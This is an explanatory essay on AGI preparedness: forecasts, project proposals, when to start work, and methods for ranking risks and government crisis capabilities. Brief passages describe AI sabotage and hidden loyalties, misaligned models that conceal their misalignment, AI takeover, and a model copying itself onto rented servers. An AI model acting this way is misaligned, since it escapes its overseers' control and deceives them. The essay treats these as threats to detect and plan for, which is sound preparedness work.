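# Concrete projects in AGI preparedness: what can be done before transformative AI, and how to choose

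## What is being prepared for, and who has proposed what

AGI preparedness is the practical work that governments, companies, researchers and funders do before artificial intelligence (AI) transforms the economy and the balance of power, so that people can handle the consequences. It includes emergency plans and rehearsals, safety standards, tests of AI systems, stronger defences against attack, and new institutions. Much of this work falls outside alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

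### The terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability, and means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

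An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does AI research and this sharply speeds up progress. Better AI finds better methods for building AI, and the next generation does the same thing faster.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first appears, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. These dates can be far apart. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so the lag may be shorter for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right. In crisis exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending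 on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

### Recent progress and the spread of forecasts

People prepare now because AI has improved quickly, nobody knows how long the remaining steps will take, and some preparations are slow. A common measure of progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Sarma and colleagues cite a METR estimate from December 2025 of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026 METR's chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest METR trusts its current tasks to measure. Sarma and colleagues also cite January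 2026 results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, ranging from about 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Tests of this kind are known to be flawed, because questions leak into training data and developers optimise for whatever the public watches.

Forecasts differ far more than the measurements do. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's news summary *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions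 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the estimates slightly further.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates for AGI from its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert named 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

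These are different milestones, because an automated coder has to replace programmers at one kind of company, while the institute's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore overstates the disagreement, but there is still real disagreement about how quickly automated coding would lead to the automation of everything else.

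The wording of a question about AGI timelines can alone change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecast dates have moved earlier in surveys, on prediction platforms and in models based on computing trends, but none of these methods has a track record on AGI itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies warn about.

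### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in detail for preparing broadly. They work at Forethought, a research group that MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded in 2024 to study the transition to superintelligent AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these give more than tenfold annual growth in "effective" training computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that developers use the whole gain to run equally capable models with less computation, and that the hardware for running them grows 2.5-fold a year. The number of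 AI researchers of fixed ability could then grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400 percent a year, about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort.

While AI contributes little to research, this growth changes little. The turning point is parity, when AI systems contribute as much research effort as people do. After that, total effort grows at close to the AI rate. To convert effort into technological progress, the two authors use a model from growth economics:

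growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For progress to run at ten times its usual pace, S must jump about 21.5-fold at the start (21.5 to the power 0.75 is about 10) and then grow by 40 percent a year to hold that pace. Over the decade, that growth multiplies S by about another 29, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold.

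Their conservative scenario far exceeds that threshold. It assumes that training runs stop growing at parity and that software progress does not become self-reinforcing, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. Under the model, that growth produces more than three hundred years' worth of progress at the present rate.

The weak point is the assumption that thinking can replace experiments. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few experiments, and that abundant AI labour would design better experiments and get more out of old data. To allow for the problem, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, and still find that projected growth exceeds it. But a footnote, prompted by the economist Phil Trammell, contains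 a less favourable model, in which extra researchers bring only logarithmic gains because some work must happen in sequence. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort yields technological growth of 19.6 percent a year, only slightly above the 15 percent that would count as a tenfold speed-up. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far research can run in parallel, probably more than on the exact growth of computing power.

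They think a century of progress in the ten years after parity is more likely than not, if the world has not agreed to slow down. They also think parity is likely within two decades.

The case for preparedness is that people would not think faster, and legislatures and regulators would not work faster, as other things sped up. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in such a period are AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, the lock-in of particular values, the treatment of AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, the handling of abundance, and problems nobody has yet thought of. Their paper argues against the view that everything depends on alignment because aligned AI would solve the other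 problems.

### Doubts about near-term AGI

Sceptics reject different steps of this argument. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, holds that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack models of the world, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning, the method behind all current leading systems, can reach it at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly, since firms must reorganise, regulators must approve, and workers and voters may resist. The rapid gains on tests since 2024 are evidence against any claim that progress has stopped, but weak evidence about how fast firms will adopt the technology. LeCun himself estimated in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years "if not a decade", which is well within the period that a government plans for, though he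 allowed that it could take much longer.

A sceptic can still support much preparation. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in cyber attack or biology may appear in systems that fall well short of AGI. Independent testing and stronger defences therefore make sense even on sceptics' timelines, and so do labour policies that respond to observed job losses. The same sceptic could consistently oppose measures that are useful only if one early forecast comes true, such as a costly reorganisation of government around AGI arriving by 2028.

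### The project lists

*Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (Finnveden, 2024) is an early and unusually wide list of work that would be especially valuable if transformative AI came within about ten years and that is not mainly about alignment or engineered pandemics. It covers governance during explosive growth, public reasoning, the rights of digital minds, backup plans for misaligned AI, and cooperation between AI systems. Most entries are research questions or draft norms. For example, the governance part, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), includes a norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion, under which no country or company may start one unless another already has or a majority of other nations agrees. It also includes a possible ceiling on world growth at five times the 2023 rate.

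Grantmakers need projects to fund, so their lists from 2025 instead describe organisations and products that a small team could start within months, such as an organisation that monitors frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), a course that helps security engineers move into AI, and a detailed plan for spending $10 billion on safety and resilience. Also in 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published the Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals for using AI to advance science and strengthen security. One of them, the Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite critical open-source software in programming languages that prevent a common class of security flaw.

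RAND approaches the subject as a defence planner would. In RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, its researchers ask which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises, and they conclude that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it. Sarma and colleagues add that governments plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and recommend the same treatment for AGI. (Language models drafted most of that review's prose; its human authors directed the work and checked the citations.)

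MacAskill's own priorities narrowed from broad areas to specific undertakings. His *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* covers six areas, among them preventing autocracy, governing deep space and developing a regime of AI rights. With Moorhouse he then wrote "Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness", which Forethought's page on William MacAskill dates to 26 March 2026. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, has eight items, in rough order of enthusiasm:

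- AI character evaluation: an independent organisation to test models' conduct against their developers' stated standards.
- Automated macrostrategy: data, tests and tools to improve AI at large strategic and philosophical questions.
- AI security assessment: independent checks for sabotage and hidden loyalties in models.
- Deals with AIs: a broker that rewards misaligned models for disclosing their misalignment.
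- Tools for collective epistemics: AI products that help the public reason well and see who has been reliable.
- Tools for coordination: AI systems that help parties negotiate and verify agreements.
- A space governance institute: a think tank on space policy and its links with AI.
- A coalition of concerned scientists: machine-learning researchers who pledge joint action if developers cross set red lines.

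The AI Futures Project has also moved from making predictions to making proposals. It released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and tentative ideas for American regulation in August.

| Proposer | Date | Main concern | Example project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | January 2024 | Governance and cooperation under explosive growth | Norms for states and companies in an intelligence explosion |
| Grantmakers | 2025 | Missing organisations and skills | A monitor of frontier developers' safety practices |
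| Institute for Progress | 2025 | Science and security | Rewriting critical open-source software |
| RAND | 2024–2026 | Government decisions under uncertainty | Exercises set on the "day after" AGI |
| Forethought | March 2026 | Decisions and power during the transition | Independent evaluation of AI character |
| AI Futures Project | July–August 2026 | The pace of frontier development | Proposals for domestic AI regulation |

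Some gaps in these lists reflect a division of labour. Finnveden and MacAskill both set engineered pandemics aside at the outset, so the absence of vaccines and pathogen detection from their lists doesn't mean they consider such work less important. Other differences are harder to explain. The rights of digital minds are a whole category for Finnveden and one of MacAskill's six areas, but they are not a separate item on the 2026 list of eight. That list does include space governance, although Forethought is much less confident that it matters now, since space may become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion.

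Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because they come from a small circle of people who have been talking to one another for years. Finnveden, grantmakers and Forethought all list tools for better public reasoning, for example. But Finnveden says that few of his ideas are original to him, thanks Moorhouse and Kokotajlo for discussion, and credits MacAskill in the governance part. Neither Finnveden nor Forethought estimates how much any project would reduce a risk or what it would cost per unit of benefit, and Forethought reports that its staff disagree about which items belong at the top.

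## Deciding what must start now and what can wait

A simple argument for doing very little of this work today starts from the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, will be either aligned or misaligned. If it is badly misaligned, it will take over, and plans for digital minds or the balance of power will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems, and it will do so faster and better than anyone could now. So only alignment needs attention beforehand.

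### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection themselves in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and accept that it is often right. If AI soon speeds up drug discovery, a chemist who screens candidate drugs by hand today only helps patients in the years before that AI arrives, because the AI's output will then far exceed the chemist's. They would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that shapes human preferences, since both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies, in case they affect other problems.

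A commenter on the online essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* takes the argument further, saying that a fully aligned AI does what its principal would want on reflection and with all the facts. If that person cares about animals, unemployment or the welfare of AI systems, the AI will deal with those issues. The commenter thinks the only open question is whose values go into the AI, and regards that as an ordinary power struggle with no deep theory to work out. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, extends deferral to AI risk itself. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building safer successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions.

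Other preparation can still be worth doing even if AI takeover is likely. In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a critic put the chance of takeover at about 90 percent and concluded that other preparation is nearly pointless. Moorhouse replied by comparing someone who puts the chance at 60 percent with someone who puts it at 1 percent. Work that only matters without a takeover has a 40 percent chance of mattering by the first person's estimate and a 99 percent chance by the second's, so the first should value it about 0.4 times as highly. Someone with the critic's estimate should value it about a tenth as highly as the second person does, which could still be enough to justify a cheap and neglected project. The critic's better argument was that if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, then not building it also removes most of the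 other problems.

### Where waiting fails

The half of the argument that covers aligned AI assumes that capable, trustworthy help will be available before the decisions must be made. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways this assumption could fail.

Some problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. A head of state or company chief who wants to seize power already has money, staff and authority, so a human takeover probably requires less capable AI than a takeover by the AI itself. If a human takeover succeeds, nobody else can use a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the people who seized power will control it. AI may also be able to disrupt public reasoning before it can help govern that disruption. Occasionally people can postpone a problem instead, for example by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now.

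*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* presents a dilemma for the commenter's argument. If developers lock in an AI's values, they must answer the moral questions beforehand. If they make it corrigible, so that it obeys its operators and lets them change its goals, the first people to control it could use it to take over. The essay's author concedes that a good person with absolute power would solve everything, but thinks power-hungry people would win the struggle for that power. So even under the strongest case for waiting, people have to settle one problem first, the distribution of power.

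Other opportunities close early because today's decisions become precedents. Governments are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that may affect how large a drone army a country later builds. MacAskill expects AI systems to get some legal rights soon, such as the right to make contracts, for commercial reasons. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* he warns that the first decisions could set the pattern for how digital minds are treated generally.

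Time lags are a separate problem. Superintelligence might not dramatically speed up treaty negotiations, and people need years to learn a subject well enough to judge advice about it. Political terms usually last years, and finding a new chief executive can take months or longer, so the leaders in place when an intelligence explosion begins may well remain through its most important part.

Finally, collecting good data, posing questions well and building software around a model could make AI useful for a particular problem months earlier. During an intelligence explosion, a few months could mean a vast amount of extra AI labour. Officials also have to be able to use it. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best public models, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest changing the procurement rules and training staff early. But access alone won't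 make politicians listen to AI advice. They can already consult impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers who are loyal to them or whom they know personally.

The AI's character also matters. It could flatter a politician and serve his narrow interests, or challenge him and refuse to serve them. Access matters too, since a small group with exclusive use of superintelligent advice would be hard to hold to account. People who favor waiting will probably find this last set of reasons the hardest to reject. The more they plan to rely on later AI, the more they should care about when it becomes useful, how it behaves and who can use it.

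### Latest start dates

For problems with a closing window, a planner can work out the last responsible moment to begin:

latest start date = date the window closes − lead time

A four-year lead time is realistic for a treaty. Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Governments started negotiating the definitive agreements five years later, and these came into force four years after negotiations began. Those governments already shared a working institution, so a treaty from scratch could well take longer.

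The forecasts here come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). Ord reports Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. For illustration, the table treats these two different milestones as the date the window closes, and assumes that date is 1 January of the year given.

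| Forecast | Window closes | Nine-month project must start by | Four-year treaty must start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (Kokotajlo), median | 2030 | April 2029 | January 2026 |
| Fast, one chance in ten | 2027 | April 2026 | January 2023 |
| Slow (Ord), median | 2038 | April 2037 | January 2034 |
| Slow, one chance in ten | 2029 | April 2028 | January 2025 |

As of October 2026, the treaty is nine months late on the fast median and has more than seven years to spare on the slow one. A planner who uses the median accepts an even chance of finishing too late. One who will accept only a one-in-ten chance should already have started the treaty on either forecast. The acceptable risk of finishing late therefore matters about as much as the choice of forecaster. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview from August 2026, Ord kept his median of 2038 but could not rule out transformative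 AI within nine months. Even the short project in the table would take at least that long.

A project that might miss the deadline can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, including a year or more after publication, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within those five years at one in five. A book begun now would then keep about 80 percent of the value it would have with no deadline. By the same reasoning, a four-year treaty begun in October 2026 would keep roughly half its value on Kokotajlo's median. A treaty is valuable enough that half may still justify starting one.

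A project's deadline needs to be estimated carefully, because the opportunity can end before transformative AI arrives. For instance, machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by choosing where to work, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to lose most of that influence once AI automates their research.

Slow projects may need to start early even if transformative AI is expected late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use current techniques are most valuable in the 2027 scenario. Outreach to students and support for junior politicians are worth much more in the later scenarios, because people need time to reach influential posts. The extra years only help if people use them, and the note warns that delaying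 some of this work has drawbacks.

### Bargains before anyone knows who will win

The philosopher John Rawls argued that the most just rules for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. *The singularity is a veil of ignorance* applies this idea to AI, arguing that the more AI changes the world, the less people can predict their future position from their present one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could use this uncertainty by each promising now that, if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it has no incentive to make that promise. Within a country, almost everyone might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later expect to belong to such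 a group will resist limits on it.

They claim that a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of all of it. A simple illustration shows why. Suppose that a share x of the future is worth √x to a state, so that each additional slice is worth less than the one before. For a state with a 20 percent chance of winning:

- guaranteed 20 percent share: √0.2 ≈ 0.447
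- 20 percent chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.2

The stronger rival also gains, because it values a guaranteed 80 percent at √0.8 ≈ 0.894 and its gamble at 0.8. The weaker state should accept any share above 4 percent (0.2 squared), and the stronger any share above 64 percent (0.8 squared). Any deal that gives the weaker state between 4 and 36 percent therefore leaves both better off than racing.

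The argument depends on diminishing returns. If value rises in direct proportion to the share, the deal and the gamble are worth the same, and a state that wants dominance for its own sake may prefer to gamble. The argument also fails if both sides are overconfident. Two rivals who each believe they have an 80 percent chance of winning will each demand a share of at least 64 percent, and those demands add up to at least 128 percent.

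The biggest difficulty is enforcement. Suppose the weaker state always keeps its word, and the stronger state, if it wins, keeps its word with probability q. The 80/20 deal is then worth 0.447 × (0.2 + 0.8q) to the weaker state, which is better than its gamble only if q is above about 0.31. The stronger state, if it intends to keep its own promise, has less to gain. By the same method, the deal is better for it only if the weaker state, after winning, would keep its word with probability above about 0.47. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China, considers conditional commitments, in which one side binds itself to cooperate if the other does. It concludes that no realistic commitment can change the relative payoffs when states believe that their survival is at stake.

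AI may make enforcement easier. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses early deals that could be backed by third parties and by AI tools that let a state bind itself. If such tools arrive in time, there is less reason to hurry. *Freeing Thucydides*, which its author calls speculative, suggests that rivals still unsure who would win could have AI systems negotiate and enforce a settlement after AGI arrives. But it also allows that one power might outgrow the rest, which would end the chance of a settlement. A later bargain therefore depends on both the tools working and the race still being close. It seems safer to start talks now and strengthen enforcement later.

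### When early work is worth most

Some work is better done later, even when it could be done now. One reason is what Ord calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

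But Ord also gives several reasons to start early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation bring benefits in every year that follows. Growth compounds, and he suggests that an hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, although he is least sure about this reason because the business examples he knows suggest lead times of only a couple of years.

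Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These were judgements without data behind them, made when the experts he cited put even odds on human-level AI by 2040, about 25 years away. He recommended a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth before the main effort on specific risks. That decade is over, and his median for transformative AI is now about twelve years away, so the same reasoning favours direct work more than it did then. He now adds that safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, which raises the value of direct work now. He still thinks specialists undervalue slow projects. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about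 half the time once AI timelines are taken into account.

Ord's distinction helps in assessing a sceptical essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. The essay notes that there has been very little progress on comparable philosophical problems in 300 years, and predicts no meaningful progress in the next ten. Solving one problem might not be enough, since failure on any of the others could be catastrophic. The essay recommends work that raises the chance of somebody eventually solving these problems. Its argument is a strong objection to a project meant only to settle, say, what rights digital minds should have, but it applies much less to training people, collecting data or giving officials access to good AI advice, which all stay useful if the answers come later.

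### Bad precedents and how to undo them

Early decisions can also do harm. A precedent may last for decades, which is a reason to set a good one now but equally a reason to fear a bad one, and MacAskill says that people are "stumbling blind" on AI rights. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* raises the same concern about private deals over future wealth, which people might make before they are wise enough to judge the terms. It proposes requiring the parties to prove they understand the deal, capping how much of their future resources they can stake, and making clearly misconceived deals voidable.

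For institutions, MacAskill suggests reauthorisation clauses, under which a law or body lapses unless its members renew it after a set period. Intelsat's interim terms worked somewhat like this, and he says their temporary status helped bring other countries in. Such a clause suits early rules on AI rights because people expect to know more later. It would undermine a power-sharing deal between rivals, because one may have won by the renewal date and could refuse to renew.

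## Ranking projects when experts disagree about the odds

The order of Forethought's eight projects reflects its authors' enthusiasm, so readers who disagree have little to check it against. More explicit methods show their assumptions. Expected-value methods weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Robust methods favor measures that work acceptably in many futures, however likely each one is.

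### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known expected-value formula in this field comes from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, turns it into a scoring system:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
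- Tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of present effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort that one extra dollar brings, so it falls as spending rises.

Neglectedness is in the formula because people tend to take the best opportunities first, and each further dollar then achieves less.

Suppose a funder has $1 million to spend on either an emergency plan for AI incidents or a training scheme for young officials. Solving the problem that either project addresses is worth 1,000 units.

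If AGI arrives before 2030, others will have spent only $5 million on emergency plans, so an extra million raises the effort by a fifth. If doubling the effort solves 10 percent of the problem, the extra million is worth 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 units. If AGI arrives later, others will have had time to spend $50 million, and the extra million is worth 2 units. The training scheme has $10 million in other funding in both cases. With early AGI, its trainees are still too junior to contribute much, so doubling the effort solves 1 percent of the problem and the extra million is worth 1 unit. With later AGI, doubling the effort solves 10 percent and the extra million is worth 10 units.

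| Project | Value if AGI is early | Value if AGI is later | Expected value at 10% chance of early AGI | Expected value at 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 20 | 2 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Training scheme | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 5.5 |

The ranking reverses when the probability of early AGI passes about 30 percent. Informed people give estimates both above and below that threshold. Ord's estimate for the next few years is close to the lower figure and Kokotajlo's is close to the higher one, though they forecast somewhat different milestones.

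The formula is also too coarse for a choice like this. On the 80,000 Hours scale, two points are a factor of ten. Its staff are reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100, and treat three points or fewer as a close call. At these probabilities, the two invented projects are never more than about 0.8 points apart. The method can therefore rule out hopeless ideas, but it can't rank a shortlist of good ones. Scores sometimes make one problem look 10,000 times as pressing as another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the difference is that large, because an error in the estimate is more likely.

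How broadly a problem is defined also affects its score. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, a narrow project such as a shutdown drill will tend to score higher than "AI governance", even if the day-to-day work is similar.

The essay *Evaluation Frameworks* makes the more basic criticism that the three factors are only a proxy for the true effect of the next dollar, which is what people want to know. 80,000 Hours agrees that comparing costs and results directly is sensible where good data on past projects exist. But such data are scarce for political advocacy and original research, which make up much of AGI preparedness.

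The worked example also depends on how much more a project achieves in one scenario than in another, which Forethought calls leverage. Its research note on timelines estimates that a future without AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because the faster transition is more likely to concentrate power. If the two dates were equally likely, someone trying to prevent takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because large sums take time to spend well. For work that improves futures without a takeover, the note favours scenarios more than ten years away. The same person might therefore rank projects differently as a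 donor than as a worker.

### What experts rate as the largest risks

Using the formula requires figures for importance. The largest recent attempt to provide them for AI is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

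Each expert rated the severity of only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

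| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With new safeguards, five remained above 10 percent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5 percent. These figures can't simply be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several risks.

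The order of the top five risks is uncertain. Their average severity scores are all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for catastrophe overlap widely (about 17 to 26 percent for dangerous capabilities, 12 to 22 percent for racing). The ranking also changes with the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when every expert chose the three risks that worried them most.

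The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, that each expert rated their own speciality, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a much worse event, the death of around 800 million people, at 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Because the estimates are for different events, we can't tell how much of the gap between them is exaggeration.

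For a funder, the main limitation is that nobody asked the experts which safeguards would work, what they would cost or what harm they might do. The difference between the two columns is a hint about tractability. Pragmatic efforts cut the risk from racing by more than half, but the risk from centralised power by only about two-fifths. Racing therefore ranks below centralised power if a funder compares the danger that remains, but above it if they compare how much danger safeguards remove. But the study's description of "pragmatic" efforts was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. A larger reduction may also partly reflect a higher starting risk.

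### Planning without agreed probabilities

The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially from risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. This is a case of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. Planners in defence, bank supervision and Dutch flood protection have developed methods for it. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert describes how analysts use several models instead of one, look for solutions that hold up under all of them, work these out with the people affected, and keep learning. One such method, robust decision making, aims to improve decisions rather than predictions, as Lempert explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

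A no-regret measure helps in many possible futures and does little harm in the rest. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) makes this kind of case for resilience, the ability to withstand AI accidents and recover from them. He describes four futures between radical abundance and human extinction, and AI accidents do more damage in some than in others. Resilience protects profits in the mildest future and may decide whether a firm or even a state survives in the worst. A country that reaches advanced AI second could still come out ahead if accidents did it less damage. The argument is plausible, but the four futures leave out who receives the benefits of advanced AI and who bears the harms. They also all assume that those benefits will be large, so resilience could look less attractive to people who expect AI to disappoint.

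Forecasts are still useful for this kind of planning. Sarma and colleagues recommend using them to build scenarios and to choose signposts, which are observable events that should prompt planners to act or revise the plan. Their examples include AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume a long wait. They also point out that a 20 percent forecast gives planners little information about whether a particular decision would change that probability.

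### Rating government capabilities against scenarios

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) turn these ideas into a procedure for governments. They object that governments rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those ranked highest. Britain's national security risk assessment, for instance, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. If a model copied itself onto rented servers today, officials would need someone to detect it, an agency in charge, and legal power over the server company. They find it easier to identify these needs than to say how likely such an event is.

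The team begins with four classes of threat and describes each with three yes-or-no axes:

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few actors have access? |
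| AI and cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations in each of the four classes, or 32 in total. The team looks for a published scenario for each combination, so that the collection covers varied cases instead of the ones people happen to be worrying about. Terrorism, for example, dominated the scenarios behind the American Target Capabilities List. Where several scenarios fit one combination, the team keeps the most severe. The matrix has 28 scenarios, so at least four combinations are empty.

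A government capability is something a government can do to a given target in a crisis, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. The team lists 65 of them. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater makes up to five judgements. Three are yes-or-no gates, and two use a three-point scale.

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this? If not, the rater stops here.
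- **Deployable (D):** could a generally competent government do it in time without specific preparation?
- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?
- **Effectiveness (E):** from 1, no different from doing nothing, to 3, changing the course of the crisis.
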